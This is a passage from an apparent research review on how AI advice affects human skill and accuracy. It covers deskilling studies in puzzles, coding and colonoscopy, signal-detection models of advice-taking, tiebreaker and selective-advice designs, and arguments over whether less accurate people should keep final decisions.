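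In the second experiment, 61% of the people with GPT-5 said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may not be an effect of asking for hints. The 37 who reported not using it at all solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had access. Ignoring the AI can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the groups' scores on the starting test did not differ significantly. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

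There is some experimental evidence that the form of help matters. Liu and colleagues report that in the high-school mathematics study by Bastani and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, a version of GPT-4 designed to tutor students did less harm than the ordinary version.

### When people have to pay for hints

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 participants for correct answers and measured their skill before and after help. In each puzzle, participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request lost participants 0.1 points in one randomly assigned group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no help.

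The researchers measured skill by how many objects people placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last stages, this rate rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. Every group learned, but people with cheap help seem to have learned less. In the last stage they were about as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had help.

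This evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference in improvement between the cheap-help and no-help groups passes only a lenient test of significance, and so does the difference in how often the two groups with help asked for it. Also, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, which makes any effect of access to help harder to detect.

Wu and colleagues also estimated each person's underlying ability from their accuracy and speed, and modelled how it changed:

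$$\text{expected change in ability} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_\theta\,\theta + \alpha_s\,s$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's ability at the start, and $s$ is the share of time on each puzzle that they spent working before asking for help, averaged across puzzles. The estimate of $\alpha_s$ was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so people who worked alone for longer tended to improve slightly more. When the researchers replaced $s$ with the number of requests for help, they found no association. Asking for help after a serious attempt may do little harm. But the researchers did not assign people to work alone for longer, and people who enjoy puzzles may persist longer and learn faster.

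### Thinking aloud and asking for the move

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined what people say to an assistant. In one study, 139 people played the end of a Connect Four game with a chat assistant, then played a similar position alone. In another, 111 people did the same with Othello, but played two positions alone instead of one. The assistant had access to the best move and would give it on request.

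In both studies, people who more often voiced their own reasoning later played better alone. In Othello, the correlation was 0.36, compared with −0.22 for asking directly for a move, although people who asked directly had done better while they had the assistant. One player, who asked where to go and then sent only "now?" four times, narrowly won the assisted game but did poorly afterwards. Because another player explained why a square looked safe, the assistant could point out a diagonal threat. That player hadn't realised that diagonals counted, and went on to tie for the best unaided score.

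These are correlations, and players who were already studying the board may have had more to say. Li and colleagues found no link between voicing reasoning and three measures of skill from before the conversation. However, those measures barely predicted unaided results even among people who never had an assistant, so a difference in ability is still possible.

The Othello study also included 100 people without an assistant. On the unaided positions, people who had used the assistant finished with an average of 0.25 more discs out of 64 than this group (confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09), so help had not clearly improved or weakened their play. But they rated their success on those positions higher. If help makes people more confident without making them better, it could lead them to override a model when they shouldn't.

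Both puzzle studies show that success with AI is a poor guide to unaided skill. Wu and colleagues found that people who had asked for help did worse without it than their performance with it suggested. In Othello, people who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone. A hospital that assessed trainees only on their assisted work could easily promote the less skilled ones.

### Programmers learning a new library

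In a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin, programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library (a collection of ready-made code). Shintani reports that those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz. Wu and colleagues add that AI help weakened people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, but that some ways of working with AI preserved learning by keeping people mentally engaged.

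The library was new to the participants, so they failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they already had. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. Still, it is more directly relevant to human oversight than the fraction problems are, because programmers need to read and debug code to catch mistakes in what an AI has written.

### Endoscopists after routine AI use

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp.

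*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

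On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A comparison of only the days with and without AI would show a gain of about three points, even though the doctors' rate had been 28.4% before the system was introduced. (The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.) Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the benefit in earlier randomised trials, where AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points. If exposure to a model makes people worse without it, a test that uses those people for comparison will overestimate the model's advantage.

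However, the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had not affected them. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

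Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a drop in detection rates. But rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those early results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a less worrying interpretation. Once a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In their published reply, the Polish researchers said that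 they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

### The Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

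| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse at detection after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted ratio in Poland was 0.69, so the Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The two studies also used different AI systems and measures of detection.

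The timing may explain why the results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to draw a box might search less thoroughly on a day without it. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI much, since it hadn't improved their detection.

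The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their first and last stages were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors at that point in their careers might be expected to improve in that time. Their raw detection rate did rise, but it showed no clear improvement once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. AI may have kept them from acquiring some skill, but the study had no comparison group that trained without AI to test this. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better than those who trained without it, but they compared only six doctors.

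A Japanese study followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who started with high detection rates continued to improve even in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates didn't change significantly. This study wasn't randomised either, and the experience doctors gained over three years could have hidden some harm from AI. Doctors in the study also found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI's boxes may draw attention to trivial growths. If so, a stable adenoma detection rate could hide a decline in finding the growths that matter most to patients.

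### From solving problems to judging advice

Most of these experiments study how people solve problems, not how they make decisions with advice. Someone working on a fraction, a logic puzzle or a piece of code has to produce an answer, and AI can produce it for them. With assistive AI, the person often only has to accept or reject a recommendation. Colonoscopy is closer to this, because the doctor decides whether a marked spot is a polyp. But the detection rate depends on how well doctors search as well as how well they judge the AI's suggestions.

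The problem-solving results are most relevant to decisions that require the same kind of work. A trainee doctor who always reads the model's diagnosis first gets little practice at reaching one, like the participants who copied answers from GPT-5. The results are less relevant where people have little skill to lose, as with the readers of hotel reviews, who were close to chance at spotting fakes before they had any help.

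The best-supported way that advice weakens people's judgment is by reducing the effort they put into a decision. In the randomised nephrology trial described earlier, doctors who knew that a suggestion was coming gave worse first answers than doctors without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a similar result for mammograms, where readers detected less when they expected AI support. There is less evidence that advice stops people learning. In the nutrition experiments in the previous section, recommendations added nothing to what people learned from feedback, but there was no sign that they reduced it.

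None of the three 2026 experiments tested whether people become worse at catching a model's mistakes. The help in the logic puzzles was always right, and the assistants in the other two had the correct answers in advance. Measuring the "habituation effect" defined by Wang and Baiocchi would address this more directly. It compares people who have had the model's advice on every earlier case with people who are seeing it for the first time, on a case where both groups get advice. An experimenter could include some wrong suggestions and count how many each group rejects.

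## Which arrangements keep a human decision and lose less accuracy?

The best-supported arrangement has a person and a model judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when the two disagree. In a re-analysis of ten datasets, it was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, although some of the gains were tiny. It works poorly when people's accuracy is close to chance. Other designs leave one person in charge and change when, how often or in what form the advice appears, but their benefits are smaller or less certain.

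### Why people lose accuracy with advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) re-analysed more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The judgments came from ten datasets covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. The person and the model disagreed at first in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the model's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the model was wrong.

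The 80% looks like good judgment, but people also kept 66% of their wrong answers, so for the most part they were keeping whatever answer they had. This was costly because the model was right in most of the disagreements. (People may be a little more open to advice than these figures suggest. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds. They counted acceptance as zero wherever nobody in the unaided group had disagreed with the model.)

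Berger and colleagues explain the loss with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Suppose that each piece of advice strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that the person accepts it if it seems plausible enough. Their success then depends on their discrimination, which is how much more plausible correct advice seems than wrong advice, and on their response bias, which is how high they set the bar for accepting any advice at all. If $a$ is the share of correct advice that a person accepts and $b$ is the share of wrong advice, counting only cases where the person first disagreed, then

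$$d' = z(a) - z(b), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(a) + z(b)]$$

Here $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Someone with zero discrimination ($d'$) can't tell good advice from bad. A positive bias ($c$) means the person leans towards rejecting advice. The average rates of 34% and 20% correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, which is weak discrimination and a strong lean towards rejection.

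If the person is right with probability $h$ and the model with probability $m$, their mistakes are independent, and the person never changes an answer they both gave, then

$$\text{accuracy with advice} = hm + h(1-m)(1-b) + (1-h)\,m\,a$$

The three terms cover cases where both were right, where the person correctly rejected wrong advice, and where the person accepted a correction. The table applies them to a person who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time. Discrimination stays at 0.43, and only the readiness to accept advice changes.

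| Readiness to accept advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across the ten datasets ($c = 0.63$) | 34% | 20% | 76.6% |
| Neutral ($c = 0$) | 58% | 42% | 80.6% |
| Strongly accepting ($c = -1$) | 89% | 78% | 84.4% |

Accepting more advice recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it can't make this person much more accurate than the model. Because they are so poor at telling right advice from wrong, their best policy is to accept nearly all of it, which gives about 85% accuracy. To exceed that, they would have to get better at spotting wrong advice.

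Which weakness matters more depends on the task. For the fake hotel reviews, the model was much more accurate than people, so simply accepting more of its advice would have helped them a great deal. For book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the model 84%. Those people were already about as ready to accept advice as to reject it, so they had little to gain from becoming more or less willing to accept it.

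### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

The alternative that Berger and colleagues propose doesn't require anyone to evaluate advice:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the model's answer, and the model produces its answer without seeing the person's.
2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the model's answer, and that judgment is final.

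Berger and colleagues call this a hybrid confirmation tree. A person still decides every case, in the sense that somebody always reached the final answer without the model. But the first person is overruled whenever the second person gives the same answer as the model.

Suppose again that mistakes are independent and that both people are right with probability $h$. The final answer is right if the first person and the model are both right, if the first person is right and the second person confirms it, or if the model is right and the second person confirms that:

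$$\text{accuracy} = hm + h(1-m)h + (1-h)\,m\,h$$

If the model is 85% accurate and people are 70% accurate, this arrangement is about 84.7% accurate (59.5% + 7.35% + 17.85%), just below the model alone. If people are 80% accurate, it is 91.2% accurate (68% + 9.6% + 13.6%), about six points above the model. If the same people instead received advice and used it at the average rates above, their accuracy would be only 76.6% and 83.4%, respectively.

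In a yes-or-no task, the final answer differs from the model's only when both people disagree with the model. The arrangement therefore beats the model when the two people are jointly right against it more often than they are jointly wrong:

$$h^2(1-m) > (1-h)^2\,m$$

People who are right 70% of the time can improve in this way on any model that is right less than 84.5% of the time, and people who are right 80% of the time can improve on any model below 94.1%. This is the human-correction condition from earlier, applied to a pair of people instead of one person. A pair can meet it more easily because two independent rejections of the model's answer are much stronger evidence against it than one.

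In practice, models and people often make mistakes on the same cases, so their errors aren't independent. In the ten datasets, the second person chose the model's answer 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The model and the first person disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, with the model right in 21 and the first person right in 13. People with advice ended up right in 17 or 18 of those 34 cases, and tiebreakers in about 21, which is also what always taking the model's answer would have given. By this rough calculation, the tiebreaker kept a human decision and lost almost no accuracy compared with using the model alone, but on average it didn't improve on the model.

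Overall, the arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gains ranged from 0.2 points on beer reviews to 6.6 on fake hotel reviews. The pooled figure may slightly overstate the benefit, because the rearrest dataset makes up 62% of the cases and had one of the larger gains. The plain average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points.

The extra accuracy requires extra work. The share of cases that needed a second opinion ranged from 20% for expert endoscopists (22% in the paper's results section) to 49% for fake hotel reviews. Some of the gain may therefore come from consulting another person rather than from keeping judgments separate. A fairer test would also let people who receive AI advice consult a colleague in disputed cases.

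Berger and colleagues paired up the answers of people who had judged the same cases without advice, so nobody in these datasets worked this way. In a hospital, the first reader would know that a model and perhaps a colleague would also judge the case, and might try less hard, as the doctors in the nephrology trial seem to have done when they expected a suggestion. A tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, which could make them more careful.

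The tiebreaker arrangement did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three, but most of the 11 wins are weak evidence that it is more accurate. In three of them, the other group had seen only an explanation, without the model's answer. In seven others, the 95% interval for the gain includes zero. In the remaining one, a study of dermatologists, the tiebreaker arrangement was about 3 points more accurate, and explanations added nothing to plain advice.

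All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance. If $h$ is 50%, even a perfect model would give a final accuracy of only 75%, because the two people would wrongly outvote it in a quarter of cases. On these reviews, people who saw the model's answer and a statement of its accuracy did 6 points better than the tiebreaker arrangement, because they followed the model more.

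The arrangement also lets through more of the model's mistakes. Compared with advice, it made the final answer right about 10 points more often when the model was right, and about 12 points less often when the model was wrong. Accuracy rose on average because the model was right 77% of the time. If a model's rare mistakes are much more harmful than people's ordinary ones, average accuracy is a poor way to judge the arrangement.

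An organisation can get more from second opinions by having high performers give them. Berger and colleagues divided people in five of the datasets into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as tiebreaker, the arrangement beat advice by 17 points when the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 points when the first person was also a high performer. With a low performer as tiebreaker, it was between 1 and 3.3 points worse than advice. A clinic could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and senior doctors read only the disputed ones.

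### Advice before or after the person has a view

A less expensive arrangement keeps one person and changes when they see the advice. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) tested this with clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show. Two contestants talk for about 20 seconds and then secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot, which averaged over £13,000. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

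Viewers predicted the contestants' choices correctly 53.5% of the time. A model that used facial expressions, voices, words, ages and the size of the prize was right 65.6% of the time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then had 597 people watch 20 clips each. Some of them saw flags on four clips, which showed that the model had rated the contestant very likely or very unlikely to steal. Three-quarters of the flags were right, but participants didn't know this.

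| Correct predictions | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clips eligible for a flag | 51.7% | 63.8% | 54.8% |
| Other clips | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| All clips | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

Flags helped much more when people saw them first, but the overall gain of nearly 5 points is partly luck. The people who saw flags first were about 3 points more accurate even on clips without flags, and they were already ahead before their first flag appeared. At most about half of the gain can have come from the flags.

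Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think that people who see a flag first look for evidence to support it, while people who have already formed a view compare the flag with that view and discount it. Of those who saw the flags first, 71% said they relied on the algorithm at least partly, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. The two groups spent about the same time on each clip, so early flags don't seem to have worked by letting people skip the task.

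The viewer decides every case, whether the advice comes early or late. But early advice seems to make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is right, and there is no evidence here that it helps them notice wrong flags. With a poor model, that willingness would make their decisions less accurate, as it did for the radiologists who rated mammograms with false suggestions already in view.

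*From Tool to Teammate* compared the two orders among 70 doctors, who also made every final decision themselves. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This difference is in the same direction as the one in the game-show experiment.

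The trial also exposed a problem specific to language models. When doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the prompt. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt contained them, compared with 3% when it didn't. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should not give the model the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own.

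### First judgments and selective advice

Many designs require the person to make a first judgment before seeing any advice. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. But when the model is much more accurate than the person, over-reliance is usually a smaller problem than under-reliance. Clinicians gave a first judgment in all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues re-analysed, and those with a stronger model rarely abandoned a first judgment that was wrong.

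*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* tested arrangements in which people made a first judgment and then received advice, either on every case or only on selected cases. In the experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants, estimating the risk that each defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. Each estimate was scored as 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

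| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| After every first judgment | 0.770 | 31% |
| After some first judgments, chosen at random | 0.755 | 68% |
| After first judgments that a second model expected the advice to improve | 0.781 | 74% |
| After exactly those first judgments that were less accurate than the algorithm | 0.825 | 72% |
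| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | – |

When workers first judged each case and then received advice on it, they closed about three-fifths of the gap between unaided workers and the algorithm. This format had also been the best of several in an earlier experiment. Giving selective advice, on only some cases, closed about three-quarters of the gap. Workers still made every prediction, and their first judgment stood when no advice appeared.

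The researchers trained the second model on 6,250 of other people's predictions so that it could learn when to advise. It used the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the worker's estimate, and it chose correctly whether to advise 74% of the time. In the last experimental condition, the researchers used the actual outcomes to choose when to show advice, and the score was 0.825. No real system could do this, but the result shows how much predictions could improve with better timing.

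Selective advice may also work because people take rare advice more seriously. Among workers who received advice at random, those who happened to see it less often were more likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23). The researchers call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice and start to ignore it, but they didn't test that explanation.

By another measure, 1 minus the plain error, workers with selective advice outscored the algorithm, 0.622 to about 0.60. This result deserves less weight because that measure favors extreme estimates. For a defendant with a 30% risk, an estimate of zero gets the best expected score, whereas under squared error an estimate of 30% does. Selective advice also changed the kind of mistakes people made. If any estimate above 30% counts as high risk, workers with selective advice wrongly classed 23% of the defendants who did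 not violate their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for workers who always saw advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who did violate their terms, compared with 42%.

When people always receive advice after making a first judgment, their first judgments soon stop being independent. Workers who never saw the algorithm's estimates gave a defendant zero risk in 10.5% of their predictions, and those predictions were more accurate than the rest. The algorithm never gave zero. Workers who saw its estimate every time almost stopped giving zero, even in their first judgments, while those who received selective advice still gave zero in 11.0% of predictions. This is a reason to hide the model's answers from first readers entirely, as the tiebreaker arrangement does.

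### One recommendation or several options

Some designers expect people to think more for themselves if advice is less direct. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. Sepsis patients often need intravenous fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors), or both. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments for each of four to six difficult written cases. A model used the records of similar patients to estimate the risk of death under different treatments. Five specialists who hadn't seen the model's output rated every treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had their highest rating for that patient.

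| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians decided every case in all the groups, and they did best with the most direct advice. They did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. No format differed significantly from no advice, so the apparent 9-point gain from a single recommendation is only suggestive.

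The model was worse than the physicians on these cases, so the experiment can't show which format loses least accuracy when the model is better. It is mainly useful for showing how physicians used poor recommendations. They often chose a neighbouring treatment, for instance by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressors by one step, and these treatments were optimal far more often than distant ones. A few physicians wrote that the advice made them reconsider the patient, and one said it felt as though someone was watching over their decision. But there were only six cases, and this habit would have helped less if the best treatments had been further from the model's poor recommendations.

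In the records of 6,928 patients, analysed before the experiment, the model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments clinicians had chosen. That advantage disappeared among patients with many abnormal test results and among those for whom very different treatments seemed plausible. Doctors want help most with patients like these, so a hospital that had seen only the average result could easily have introduced the model's advice where it was weakest.

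### Letting the model decide some cases

Organisations can also have people decide which cases to leave to the model, instead of deciding every case. In the conditional delegation experiment described at the start, Lai and colleagues had 240 online workers write keyword rules for when to trust a toxicity model. No person then judges the comments the model handles. When the model's training data came from the same source as the comments, the rules made it more precise, and the combination also beat using keyword rules alone to report every matching comment. When the training data came from elsewhere, the rules still improved the model, but not enough to beat keyword rules alone.

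Moderators can also notice when a model is failing. Lai and colleagues ran a version of their model on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged so many harmless comments. Some people will also let a model make decisions that they could make themselves. In another of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's experiments, 53% of participants chose to let the algorithm make the prediction for flagged clips.

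Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, has proposed a similar arrangement for medicine. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, AI would read the scans it is confident about and clinicians would read the rest, with AI advice only when they are unsure. This follows from the experiment, in which advice helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. But no doctor would decide the confident cases, and the arrangement works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether its reading is correct.

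In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence is a good enough basis for choosing between its answer and people's. They gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and more than 420 online participants questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. They adjusted the model's stated confidence to match its record on some of the questions, then used it to decide whether to count the model's answer or the participants' majority answer. On the 952 test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, people 49.9%, and the best way of routing questions between them 69.3%.

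That gain amounts to about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from luck. The model's answer was final on 93% to 99% of the questions, so people decided very few. Sending more questions to people could have helped only by picking out those that people got right and the model got wrong. These made up just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones they were. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

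Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers with short explanations raised people's accuracy on 122 such questions from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone was right on 37.7% of them, so handing these questions to the participants without help would have lowered accuracy. Most of the improvement came on questions that the model had got right, but the participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of its mistakes.

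## Should people keep the final decision when they are less accurate?

Less accurate people should keep the final decision when it depends on more than a prediction, or when there is evidence that their overrides do more good than harm. In other cases, the arguments for human authority mostly support something narrower, such as a right of appeal or an organisation that answers for the results. The main legal rules in Europe and the United States instead call for human involvement in many decisions without requiring evidence that it improves those decisions.

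### Someone has to answer for the decision

Accountability is probably the most common reason for keeping people in charge. Berger and colleagues cite it as one reason people must stay involved even when a model performs better, since a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be legally and ethically accountable. A patient who is harmed by a wrong diagnosis can ask the doctor to explain it, complain to a medical board or sue. If the doctor was careless, the board can order retraining or revoke her license.

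But an organisation can be responsible for a decision that none of its staff made. Hospitals are already responsible for the results of automatic blood analysers, although nobody judges each sample. They could take the same responsibility for a diagnostic model, and they have more money than a doctor to compensate patients and more power to fix the fault. Blaming the doctor can also be unfair. If she had two minutes for the case and no way to check the model's answer, she had little control over the mistake.

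Accountability is a better reason for human authority when the decision passes judgment on someone, as a criminal sentence does. A prisoner can reasonably want a named judge to take responsibility for the sentence and give reasons for it in public.

### Goals, facts and changing conditions

A model predicts something that its developers could measure, and a decision usually involves more than that. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has cancer with probability $p$. If a biopsy does an amount of good $B$ when there is cancer and an amount of harm $C$ when there isn't, it is worth doing when

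$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The model estimates $p$ but not $B$ or $C$. If $B$ is nine times $C$ for one patient, the threshold is 10%. For a frail patient, $B$ might be only three times $C$, which raises the threshold to 25%. If both have a 15% risk, the first patient should have the biopsy and the frail patient shouldn't, even if the model's estimate is perfect for both.

This gives people authority over the goal, but not over the prediction. A doctor who rules out a biopsy because the patient is frail is weighing harms. If she rules it out because she thinks the model's estimate of 15% is too high, she is making her own prediction, and the model's may be better. People can also settle many goals in advance. A hospital could agree on thresholds with its patients and apply them consistently. Defendants in New York, by contrast, faced a lenient or a strict judge depending on who was on duty.

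General rules don't cover every case, though. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring model whose provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews, the ratio is 75% and the selection fails. But the employer may still judge the process fair, because one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal. European courts might not decide by the ratio either, because they have relied more on context than on statistics in discrimination cases. Someone has to decide whether the selection was fair, and a more accurate prediction of job performance wouldn't settle that question.

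People may also know facts that the model lacks. In *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging*, Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026) give the example of haemoglobin levels during treatment for prostate cancer, which affect what the doctor should do next but don't appear on a scan. They want physicians to keep full authority over the final decision, with AI supplying information and flagging its own uncertainty.

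A hospital could respond by giving the model the blood results. That would shrink the doctor's advantage, though the model would still lack facts that nobody records. Doctors also don't always use extra information well, as the clinicians who were less accurate than simple formulas showed. A narrower rule would let doctors override the model only when they can name the fact it lacks. The hospital could then check whether these overrides are right.

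Rahmim and colleagues also point out that most health systems can't detect when a model starts to get worse, for instance after a scanner upgrade or a change in the mix of patients. A doctor who looks at every case might notice if the model failed badly, but she would be much less likely to notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. If she sees 40 cases a month, the model would make about six mistakes instead of four, which could easily be chance, and she might not learn of them for months. A hospital that tracked 4,000 cases would find about 600 mistakes instead of 400. The risk that a model will get worse as conditions change is therefore a better reason to monitor it centrally than to let each doctor overrule it.

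### The wish to be heard

People often want to explain their side to another person when a serious decision is being made about them. A defendant may want to explain that he missed an earlier court date because he was in hospital. His explanation could make the decision more accurate, but many people would want the chance to give it even if it changed nothing. They think someone with power over them should have to listen.

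A hearing is worth little if the listener always follows the model's score. It can also take place after the decision. An organisation could let the model decide, then give anyone who objects a hearing with a person who can change the result. Staff would then have more time for disputed cases, where they are more likely to learn something that the model missed. But people with little time, money or confidence are the least likely to appeal, so the model's mistakes about them might go uncorrected.

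### The case for letting the model decide

Wrong overrides harm people. Suppose that a hospital's doctors, with a model's advice, are right in 80% of 10,000 cases a year, and that the model alone would be right in 85%. Letting the doctors make the final decision then leads to 500 more wrong diagnoses a year. The patients affected are easy to overlook because when a doctor rejects a correct suggestion, the result looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The same mistake by an unsupervised model might be reported in the newspapers, though the patient would be harmed just as much in either case.

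A person who can't judge the model's advice also gives false assurance. When a doctor signs a diagnosis, the patient assumes that someone competent has checked it, and the hospital may see less need to test the model. The check may also be hurried. Ben Green, who researches algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, observes that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

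Defenders of human authority can reply that the 85% figure is only as reliable as the test that produced it, which the model's maker may have run. A model's mistakes can also affect more patients than one doctor's, because a hundred hospitals that use the same model will all miss the same disease. And if doctors stop making diagnoses, some may lose the skill they would need when the model fails.

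These are serious objections to installing a model and leaving it alone. Hospitals can meet them in part with independent tests, a second model from another developer, and regular practice without AI. But the objections don't show that a less accurate doctor should make the final decision in every case in the meantime.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions by an algorithm alone. Others stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, or require them to understand it well enough to be meaningfully involved.

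Green argues that all of these policies depend on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect. Yet the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency and the company that sold it a risk score can both answer complaints of bias by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the score then causes harm, both can blame the official for failing to catch the error.

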